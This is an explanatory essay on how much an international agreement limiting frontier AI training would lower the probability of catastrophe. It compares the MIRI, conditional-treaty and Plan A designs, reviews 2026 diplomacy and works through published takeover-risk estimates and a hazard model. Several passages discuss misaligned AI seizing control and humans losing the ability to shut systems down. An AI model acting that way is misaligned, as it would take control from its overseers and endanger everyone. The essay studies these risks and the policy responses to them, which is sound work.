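# How much one international agreement on AI training would change the probability of catastrophe

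## What would the agreement be, and what does its effect on the probability mean?

An international agreement on AI training is a proposed treaty under which governments would limit how far, or how fast, anyone may develop the most capable AI systems. Its supporters fear that such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, the permanent loss of human control to AI, or a disaster of similar scale. No binding agreement of this kind exists as of December 2026. Its effect would be the difference between the probability of catastrophe with the agreement and the probability without it. Nobody can observe both futures, so every estimate of the effect is either a person's judgment or the output of a model built on such judgments.

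The systems at issue are frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, including those that a company keeps for its own use. To train such a system, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to process enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting the system's internal numbers a little at each step so that its output improves. Training compute is the total calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

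### Why the limit falls on chips

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most of them set a threshold of training compute and regulate whatever exceeds it. One reason is that more compute tends to produce more capable models, a pattern called a scaling law, although it is only a regularity observed so far. The other is that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase the paper takes from earlier work. Chips are physical, whereas a treaty that governed only ideas and program code would have little to inspect, because both can be copied freely.

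The supply chain explains why. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can design the chips, and fewer still can make them. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. He notes that all such firms are in the United States, in China, or in places that depend heavily on one of the two. The American and Chinese governments could therefore find out where new chips went if both wanted to.

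The compute threshold is much less settled. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four groups, so the strictest is one ten-thousandth of the loosest. The experts also don't fully agree on which compute to count. Some would count only the main training run, while others would include the compute used to refine the model afterwards and to run it.

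A fixed limit also weakens as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to get the same capability. A limit that blocks a dangerous model one year may permit it a few years later. Some proposals therefore have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite would do it every couple of months. The size of the agreement's effect depends heavily on how quickly the limit weakens.

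### Three designs

An agreement could either stop frontier AI development until someone judges it safe to continue (a halt agreement) or let development continue slowly under inspection (a pacing agreement). Three published designs cover most of this range.

| Design | What it forbids | Who must join | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), November 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unapproved training above 10^22; research that leads towards superintelligence | The US and China first, then as many states as possible | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades later |
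| Conditional treaty, March 2025 | Training above a compute threshold without audits; further development if the auditing institutes find the risk unacceptable | States whose AI safety institutes form an international network | A standing regime, with pauses only when the institutes order them |
| Plan A of the AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Large-scale training outside audited data centres or above a shared ceiling on capability | The US and China, with other states as observers | After a pause from 2035 to 2040, if AI has by then proved trustworthy |

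The strictest of the three designs comes from MIRI, a research group that has warned of extinction from AI for many years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They estimate that two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Both are above the treaty's upper threshold, so it would forbid anyone to train either of them again from scratch, though people could go on using existing models.

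To make the thresholds enforceable, Scher and colleagues would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip; 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.) An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of 16, running at half that rate, would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

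The MIRI design restricts some machine-learning research as well as chips, because developers could still make AI more capable by finding better algorithms even if large training runs were banned. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch violations of the research limits. An executive council that starts with the United States and China would govern the arrangement. States that refuse to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if nothing else stopped it. Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

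Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a conditional treaty that would by default allow a developer to go above the compute threshold, provided that auditors examine the model, the company's information security and its internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would have to do much less than under MIRI's proposal, and they could start some of it at once.

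The audit is the agreement's weak point. Britain's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti: a model that fails a test for some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping an amateur make a weapon. The institutes would therefore often have evidence that proves neither safety nor danger, and the treaty's effect would depend on who has the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe, the treaty could nearly halt AI development. If the institutes must show that it is dangerous, there might never be a pause, even with every party complying fully.

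Plan A lies between these two in strictness, but unlike them it is a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, wrote it as a year-by-year account that runs to 2040. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that the story assumes an unusually wise American government, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from cheating. The story is a description of what a good deal might look like, not a forecast that one will come.

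In the story, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones, 98.5% of which the group estimates they could locate. All of these chips go into data centres that each side may inspect. From the early 2030s, the same companies as before train new models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts. They spend the following years using those systems, locked inside secured data centres, to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments give the aligned systems a final say over a few critical matters such as nuclear weapons.

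The AI Futures Project does not propose the lasting halt that MIRI favors, mostly because it doubts that a deal between rivals can last for many decades. Over that time, the parties fall out, the hidden 1.5% of chips keeps running, and ordinary hardware improves until almost anyone could train a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues worry about some of the same developments but still prefer a halt for as long as alignment takes. The two groups largely agree that superintelligence is dangerous but disagree about how long a treaty can hold, which is one of the terms in the calculation.

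### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments have not yet agreed to anything that resembles these designs. The nearest thing is a dialogue that the United States and China set up to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits when President Xi visited Washington in late September 2026. The White House calls it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither step limits what anyone may train. Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and gave the American lead as a reason, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News).

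Even the incident channel needs a lot of work before the two governments can use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents warrant a call. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

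The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a real change of tone for Trump, who had long treated regulation as a gift to China. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump had declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes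 linger*, expected the two to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 political leaders signed at the start, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

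The call is only a weak start toward an agreement on training, though, because it is not binding and sets no thresholds. Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that France led in November, has much the same weaknesses. Canada and several other governments signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies promised early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has yet explained how the signatories would enforce it.

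Inside the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined a White House accord on AI safety that is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report from iXBT, connects this gap with an open letter in which 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international oversight body. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These measures may well catch some dangerous behaviour in models, but they do not limit the models' size or capability.

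### The effect as a difference between two probabilities

The effect of an agreement is the probability of catastrophe without it minus the probability with it, in percentage points, holding equal everything the agreement does not cause. Reducing the risk from 30% to 10% and reducing it from 3% to 1% both cut it by two-thirds, but the first is an effect of 20 points and the second is an effect of 2.

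Both probabilities have to cover the same period, with a stated end date, because otherwise an estimate can make a delay look like a lasting reduction in risk. During a ten-year halt, the risk from new frontier systems would be low because nobody would be building them, but the risk over the whole century might not fall. If developers resumed exactly where they stopped, having learned nothing, the treaty would mostly have delayed the danger.

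The estimated effect of an agreement depends heavily on what would happen without it, which is usually the part people describe most vaguely. One possibility is an unrestrained race, in which companies and states develop AI as fast as they can. An agreement tends to look best when compared with such a race, because that is where there is the most risk to remove.

Another possible alternative to a global treaty is a pause by one country alone. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In September 2026 Trump put the American lead at a year or a year and a half, which would make the gain somewhat larger, though he had reason to exaggerate. Either way the pause would be short, and most of the benefit of an agreement lasting many years would come on top of it. Scher and colleagues also consider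 a deal between the United States and China that is not enforced on other countries. They expect it to hold only until the next-closest developer catches up, probably in a couple of years. If that deal is the realistic alternative, a global treaty should be credited only with what it adds beyond that period.

As of December 2026, the best baseline for measuring a treaty's effect is a world with voluntary commitments, because the White House accord and the Paris call already exist. Any risk they remove would be removed without a treaty, so an analyst who compares a treaty with a pure race credits the treaty with that reduction too. The reduction may be small, because the commitments require little, but it could grow if the accord became enforceable.

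Governments are most likely to sign a strict treaty after something has badly frightened them. In Plan A, the American government proposes a deal only after several alarming advances in AI have convinced it that it has lost control of events. The treaty's effect should therefore be measured against the probability of catastrophe in a world where governments are just as frightened but don't sign, rather than against today's probability. The risk in that world might be higher than today's, since AI would be further along, or lower, since frightened governments would probably do something at home even if the talks collapsed.

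### Kept, signed, or only attempted

Two people who agree on every fact may still give very different estimates of how much a treaty would cut the risk. The one who says it would cut the risk enormously could be thinking of a treaty that all parties honour, while the one who says it would do next to nothing could be thinking of a campaign for a treaty that governments will probably never sign.

The effect if the parties keep the agreement is the simplest to write down: it is P0 − P(kept), where P0 is the risk without an agreement and P(kept) the risk if everyone honours it. But a real treaty comes with no such guarantee. Parties may cheat or walk out, and the effect of signing has to include that possibility. Let q be the chance that the parties keep the agreement, and P(fails) the risk if they sign it and it then breaks down. Then:

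**effect = P0 − [q × P(kept) + (1 − q) × P(fails)]**

The expression in square brackets is the average risk after signature, with each outcome weighted by its chance. To see it work, take some numbers that are invented purely for illustration. Say that the risk without an agreement is 30%, that it falls to 10% if the parties keep the agreement, and that it rises to 35% if the agreement fails, perhaps because the side that cheats first gets far ahead in secret. Give the agreement a 60% chance of holding. Then:

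effect = 30 − [0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 35] = 30 − [6 + 14] = 10 points

If the agreement were certain to hold, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The chance that it fails cuts that reduction to 10 points, even though the agreement is more likely than not to hold.

Signing the agreement has no effect on the probability of catastrophe when q equals (P(fails) − P0) divided by (P(fails) − P(kept)), which with the same invented numbers is 5 divided by 25, or 20%. If q is lower, signing raises the probability. But if a failed agreement leaves the world no worse off than no agreement, signing cannot raise the probability, however low q is. The effect of signing therefore depends partly on whether a broken treaty is dangerous or merely useless, and people who favour agreements and people who distrust them often disagree about this.

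The effect of the same treaty also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the risk is 20% with the treaty and 30% in an unrestrained race, a difference of 10 points. If voluntary commitments would have brought the risk down to 26% anyway, the treaty's effect is 6 points. If frightened governments would have passed strict laws of their own and reached 22%, it is 2 points.

The value of q depends on the agreement's design. A halt that must last for decades has more time to break down than a five-year pause, so the MIRI treaty could have both a lower P(kept) and a lower q than Plan A. The conditional treaty might have a high q because governments find it easy to honour an agreement that seldom stops them from doing anything, but its P(kept) would then be close to P0. The effect of a failure also depends on how the agreement fails. A treaty that collapses openly after eight years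 has allowed eight years of safety research, while one that a party secretly breaks from the first month may have achieved nothing. A more careful version of the formula would give each kind of failure its own probability and its own risk of catastrophe.

The remaining effect is that of attempting a treaty, since someone deciding whether to spend money or political capital on one can choose only to make the attempt. If s is the chance that the attempt leads to signature, its expected effect on the risk is s times the effect of signing, plus (1 − s) times the effect of a failed attempt. If s is 10%, again an invented figure, and a failed attempt changes nothing, then the 10-point effect of signing becomes an expected effect of 1 point for the attempt.

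Failed attempts probably do change the risk, and this matters a lot when s is low. If the campaign fails but leaves behind better domestic laws that lower the risk by a single point, the expected effect of trying almost doubles, to 1.9 points. The expected effect falls to 0.1, and the effort is barely worth making, if failure instead raises the risk by a point because the two powers become more suspicious of each other. Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 gives no firm basis for choosing s. Trump's refusal to slow down is a reason to set it low, at least for the next year or two, but he talked of joint guardrails two months later, so it may not stay low.

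## What numbers have people given for the effect?

Only a few people have published probabilities of catastrophe both with and without an international agreement, and most of them helped write Plan A. Their estimates of the risk are about 15 to 70 percentage points lower with an agreement, depending on the person. All of these figures are personal judgments.

The largest difference within one person's consistent set of estimates comes from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked five plans by how much political will they need, and put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which needs the most, and 75% under Plan E, which needs the least. In Plan A, governments cooperate closely and gain about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one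 to three years. In Plan C, the leading company can use only its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D leaves the work to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and little support from management. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

The 68-point gap between them overstates the effect of an agreement, because a world without a treaty could be in Plan B, C or D instead of Plan E, the bottom of the scale. The effect would be 68 points only if governments and companies did almost nothing without a treaty. Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, neither of which needs a treaty.

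### Estimates from the authors of Plan A

Greenblatt later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, which uses a similar lettering scheme with somewhat different definitions. His co-author Eli Lifland estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, in which AI seizes control to pursue goals that nobody meant it to have. He assumed that the United States attempts each plan starting in early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lists his median estimates, and subtracting each from 100% gives the risk of a misaligned takeover.

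| Plan | Risk of misaligned takeover | Risk above Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| A: a verified slowdown agreed with China | 28% | – |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme, with the extra lead spent on safety | 50% | 22 points |
| C+: a slowdown through American regulation alone | 55% | 27 points |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 32 points |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 75% | 47 points |

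Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. His estimates also cover only misaligned AI takeover, which would not include a dictator with perfectly obedient AI. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recalls that the project's earlier scenario, AI 2027, predicted that a race would end in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Lifland separately gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future, against 10% for Plan D. That leaves a 30% chance, by his estimates, that Plan A avoids a takeover but leads to something less than great.

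In this table, Plan A lowers the risk by 47 percentage points compared with a race and by 27 compared with American regulation. Nobody knows which alternative would happen, so it makes sense to average them. Five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is, and all five think the race is the most likely, with probabilities between 25% and 50%. If you weight Lifland's risks by the midpoint of their range for each of the four plans without an agreement, the average risk is just under 65%. Plan A would lower that by 36 or 37 points. This calculation is rough because it combines five people's probabilities with one person's risks, but it describes the world without an agreement better than the race alone does.

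AI Futures Project has also published a more hopeful figure for regulation by one country. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) works through an example in which American AI companies, going at full speed, would take a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. In the example, outside assessors estimate a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at that pace. The American government then limits how much risk each company may run per month, and the total risk falls to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The authors offer these numbers only "for the sake of example" and stress that they are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is.

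That 40% is well below the 55% that Lifland gives for Plan C+, although both describe American regulation without a treaty. This is probably because the example assumes assessors who do their job well, whereas Lifland's figure is a median across better and worse versions of the policy, including some that slow companies by only two months. Plan A removes a further 27 points of risk if the starting point is 55%, but only 12 if it is 40%. The smaller figure is slightly unfair to the treaty, since it compares a good version of domestic regulation with a middling version of Plan A. Still, anyone who believes that the United States could regulate well on its own should expect an international agreement to reduce the risk by much less.

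Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, expects more from it. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and one bullet in six chambers gives a similar chance, 17%. He still thinks every alternative is worse.

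In another interview that month, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of things going horribly wrong. The number was widely repeated as a probability of extinction, but Hamamoto points out that he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control. Subtracting 15% from 70% gives an effect of 55 points, which probably understates the effect his views imply, because his 70% is an overall forecast that already includes some chance that governments reach a deal. If that chance were 10%, to take an illustrative figure, the risk without a deal would have to be about 76% for the overall risk to average 70%, and the effect would be 61 points. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90% if the alternative to a deal is a full-speed race, which makes the effect 75 points.

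Kokotajlo's 15% for a "total catastrophe" is lower than any of the individual estimates of misaligned takeover under Plan A, which range from 19% to 30%. He may be using a narrower definition that leaves out takeovers most people survive. Greenblatt's 7% from 2025 is lower still, perhaps because he was imagining a better-executed agreement than those later considered in Plan A. Subtracting one published number from another without checking what each one covers can easily change the apparent effect by ten points.

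### How much risk is there to remove?

Plan A gives estimates of the takeover risk under its agreement that differ by only 11 points, from 19% to 30%. For a full-speed race, the figures in Lifland's comparison range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo), and Plan A mentions one author who puts the risk nearer 40%. If both men's figures for Plan A lie within the 19% to 30% range, Greenblatt thinks the agreement would remove between 15 and 26 points of risk compared with a race, and Kokotajlo thinks it would remove between 60 and 71, almost entirely because they disagree about the risk without a treaty.

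The authors also disagree about a milder alternative. In the scenario's version of Plan C, the leading American company pauses briefly, its rivals catch up, and development resumes with more safety work than before. Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, put the risk of takeover there at about 70%. Lifland and Romeo Dean say about 50%, Brendan Halstead about a third, and Greenblatt about 20%. Greenblatt's figure is close to the lowest that any of them gives for Plan A. If he is right, and if something like that story is what would happen without a treaty, then the treaty would reduce the risk of takeover by almost nothing. (He may have been judging this particular story more kindly than Plan C in general. Lifland seems to have done so, as his figure in the table is 60%.)

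How much an agreement can reduce the probability of catastrophe depends on how high that probability would be without it. Lifland estimates that Plan A would remove a little under two-thirds of the risk from a race. For someone who puts that risk at 1%, the same proportional cut would be only about 0.6 percentage points.

Many people start from a much lower baseline than the Plan A authors. The essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* combined forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, into a 17% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. It divided this by a 65% chance that anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by 2070, which gives a 26% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The division is valid only if no such catastrophe would happen unless general AI is built by 2070. The essay also concedes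 that nobody knows how the forecasters arrived at their answers. If the 17% is right, a treaty that removed the same share of the risk as Lifland's Plan A would lower the probability of catastrophe by about 11 points instead of 47.

The gap can be far wider than this. In 2022 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a report that split the risk from power-seeking AI into a chain of steps, and several reviewers gave their own probability for each step. According to the same essay, their results differed by a factor of about a million, which is the difference between 50% and one in two million. A shared framework doesn't lead to similar estimates if people disagree about nearly every step in it. These reviews are four years old, and AI has become much more capable since, so some of the lowest numbers might be higher today.

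Some sceptics decline to give a number. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he didn't know where to begin, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Lee and disagrees, but accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. I think this describes the dispute correctly, if "oppose" means believing that the plan would sacrifice a lot for very little safety.

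The baseline also depends on the definition of catastrophe. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article from August 2026, reports that Plan A puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10% to 30%. That is far below its figures for a takeover in a race, presumably because it assumes people could survive under AI that they no longer control. By these estimates, an agreement could lower the probability of extinction by at most 30 percentage points. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, which compiles many such probabilities, warns that they differ in what counts as doom, over what period, and under what conditions.

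Irreversible takeover is also hard to define. The AI Futures Project considers an early threshold, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one, such as the death of more than a billion people. The early threshold gives a higher probability, since AI could cross it without ever reaching the late one.

### Why a high baseline isn't enough

Researchers at MIRI, the group behind the strictest of the proposed treaties, think the risk without a halt is extreme, but Nate Soares, who leads the group, doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a reaction quoted by thezvi, he predicts that humans who work on alignment together with AI will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it.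 Plan A's five-year pause is also much shorter than the decades MIRI's treaty allows for.

Kokotajlo shares part of this worry. He told 80,000 Hours that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He is more hopeful than Soares because he thinks researchers could first build honest, cooperative AI of roughly human ability, then have vast numbers of copies do the work at high speed. They disagree about whether anyone can trust AI's help with alignment before alignment is solved. If Soares is right, extra years spent this way would produce a lot of convincing but mistaken research.

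The agreement lowers the risk only in futures where catastrophe would happen without it but not with it. On Lifland's figures, these make up 47% of possible futures, assuming that Plan A never causes a catastrophe that a race would have avoided. Humanity avoids catastrophe with or without the agreement in another 25%, and catastrophe happens either way in the remaining 28%. A sceptic like Lee moves most of the 47% into the group that is safe either way, while Soares moves much of it into the group that is lost either way, so both would conclude that Plan A does little.

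Soares does see one way Plan A could help. Trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down frontier development altogether, which he thinks "has a shot". He gives no percentage for this. Lifland's comparison has no risk figure for a shutdown either, although Plan A says a shutdown might be better than its own proposal. So the halt agreement that MIRI wants has no estimate to compare with the 28% for Plan A.

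### Conditional figures and causal effects

Nobody appears to have asked a broad group, in a survey or public forecasting question, how likely catastrophe is if governments sign an agreement and how likely it is if they don't. Most of the people who have estimated both probabilities designed the plan, and they probably wouldn't have spent so long on it if they expected it to fail. A wider survey would help with this bias but would have another problem.

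The difference between the probability of catastrophe with an agreement and the probability without one is not necessarily the effect of the agreement. In a world where the United States and China sign a treaty, governments are probably better at handling AI and more worried about it, perhaps after a smaller disaster. Such governments would lower the risk somewhat even without a treaty.

The treaty's effect is especially hard to isolate in Plan A. The story also has an unusually wise American government and, according to *Introducing Plan A*, AI forecasting tools that give voters and politicians much better advice than they get today. Anyone who estimates the risk in this world is judging the treaty, the government and the tools together.

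Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Imagine 100 possible worlds. In 30 of them governments are alarmed about AI, and the risk without an agreement is 30%. In the other 70 they are complacent, and the risk without an agreement is 70%. An agreement lowers the risk by exactly 10 points in every world. Alarmed governments are much more likely to sign, so 16 of the 30 alarmed worlds have an agreement, but only 4 of the 70 complacent ones do. The average risks are then:

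- with an agreement: (16 × 20% + 4 × 60%) / 20 = 28%
- without an agreement: (14 × 30% + 66 × 70%) / 80 = 63%

A forecaster who knew all of this and answered both conditional questions correctly would report a difference of 35 points. The agreement causes only 10 of those points. The other 25 arise because the worlds where it is signed were already safer. Their average risk would have been 38% even if nobody had signed.

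The error can also hide an agreement's effect. Suppose that governments sign only after AI has turned out to be unusually dangerous, when the risk without an agreement is 80%, and that signing lowers it to 50%. If the risk is also 50% in the calmer cases where nobody signs, the two conditional figures are identical, and the agreement seems to do nothing even though it lowered the risk by 30 percentage points where it was signed. For Plan A, the assumption of a wise American government makes an exaggerated effect more likely than a hidden one.

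The best defence of the published estimates is that Lifland's method is closer to an imagined experiment than to simply asking which worlds sign treaties and how those worlds fare. He assumed that the United States would attempt every plan from the same date, and he took a median across good and bad ways of carrying each one out. He also has a mechanism in mind, which is delay. He estimates that getting from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover would take about six years under Plan A and about one year in a race. A treaty that held would cause most of that delay directly, whatever mood had led governments to sign it.

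Some of the extra concern may still count as part of the agreement's effect. If negotiations teach officials what AI can do, or if inspectors hired to count chips also discover unsafe practices, the agreement has caused the resulting improvements. The authors disagree a good deal, but they all put the risk of takeover lower under Plan A (30% at most) than in a full-speed race (about 40% at least).

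Comparing Plan A with Plan C+ instead of with the race reduces the error. An American government that restrains its own companies must already be worried about AI, so the two worlds have more in common apart from the treaty. With this comparison, Lifland's figures give an effect of 27 points. Some error remains because Plan A also needs a Chinese government willing to cooperate, and such a government might well have been more careful even without a treaty.

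## How does a model get from a pause to a lower probability?

The estimates so far are mostly judgments about whole futures. Another approach is to assign each month its own chance of catastrophe and calculate how a pause changes the total. The economist Li Gan does this for two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In Gan's model, the risk is 80% if the two race, 27% if both pause for a year, and 2.3% if both pause for three years.

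The model covers the takeoff period, which runs from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. In the AI Futures Project's example, a developer going at full speed takes 18 months to get through it. Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, because computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. The leading developer takes about 15 months to get halfway and 3 more to finish.

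### Hazard and safety knowledge

The hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan splits it into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a capable system in use, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much stronger the new system is. Safety research reduces both:

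**hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−S)**

Speed is the capability gained per month, and S is the safety knowledge that researchers have built up. When S is zero, e^(−S) is 1, so the hazard is not reduced. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained early also reduces the hazard from later, stronger systems.

In this formula, extra time lowers the risk only if safety researchers use it well. A developer who takes twice as long to reach the same capability still takes the same steps, so the total step hazard stays the same, but the developer spends more months with each dangerous system in use.

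Gan adds up the hazard over the takeoff period to get a total, H, and converts it to a probability with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H). P is smaller than H because catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only to futures where it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The gap is wider for larger risks. A probability of 75% means that e^(−H) is 0.25, so H is ln 4, or about 1.39.

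In Gan's scenario a developer who spends 5% of its computing power on safety adds 0.086 to S each month. A year adds 1.03, and e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, so a year of safety research leaves 36% of the hazard at every later stage. Suppose that a single developer facing a 75% risk pauses for that year before going any further, and then carries on exactly as planned:

- hazard after the pause: 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493
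- hazard during the pause, from the system already in use: 0.018
- total: H = 0.511, so P = 1 − e^(−0.511) = 40%

The pause removes 63% of the cumulative hazard, H, but only 47% of the probability of catastrophe. When the risk is very high, some of the hazard a pause removes is in futures where a catastrophe would happen anyway. Once H is well below 1, the probability falls by almost the same proportion as H.

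### What an agreement adds to a pause by one country

Gan then adds a second country. The leader has the most capable AI, and the follower is six months behind and learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If they race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%, with 67 percentage points from the leader's systems and 13 from the follower's. In a mutual pause, both stop making their AI more capable and continue their safety research. The leader moves the freed computing power into safety research, but the returns diminish, so eleven times the computing power makes it learn only about 2.2 times as fast.

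The table gives the results if both countries comply throughout.

| Gan's assumptions | Race | 12-month mutual pause | 24-month mutual pause | 36-month mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 27% | 7% | 2.3% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18 | 87% | – | 26% | 10.3% |
| The first arrival does not end the other country's danger | 99% | – | 79% | – |

In the baseline, the first year of the pause lowers the risk by 53 percentage points, the second by about 20, and the third by less than 5. A fourth year would lower it by less than one more point, to 1.5%.

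However, a 12-month pause by the leader alone already lowers the risk to 29%. An agreement of the same length therefore lowers it by only two more percentage points. The follower keeps working during the leader's pause, but it starts at a low level of capability, where there is little hazard in the model, and needs the whole year to catch up. By then the leader has done a year of safety research and can restart.

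The agreement allows a longer pause, because a leader pausing alone would fall behind after 12 months. AI Futures Project similarly estimates that domestic restraint can gain about a year if China doesn't follow, and that an international deal could gain years or even decades. Compared with the leader's best solo pause, a mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk by 22 points and one of 36 months by about 27.

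This comparison is rather generous to the leader acting alone, because it assumes that the leader's government would pause until the follower caught up. Most governments would probably end the pause sooner. Scher and colleagues also thought that the United States could gain only about six months by pausing alone. If they are right, a one-year agreement adds more than two points.

The risk also depends on the form of domestic restraint. If the leader's government leaves 5% of computing power for capability research and reserves 25% for safety, the risk in the model is 41%. If it caps the monthly hazard instead, the global risk rises to 97%, because the cap slows the leader near the end of the takeoff period and the follower can then catch up with highly capable and poorly understood systems. A treaty therefore looks far better when compared with a hazard cap than with a well-timed pause.

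### The sprint after the pause

The 2.3% for a three-year pause is calculated with computing power still doubling every six months while both countries wait, so there is 64 times as much of it by the end of the pause. In Gan's baseline, the leader restarts in month 36 and finishes in month 39.6, covering in less than four months what would have taken 18 without a pause.

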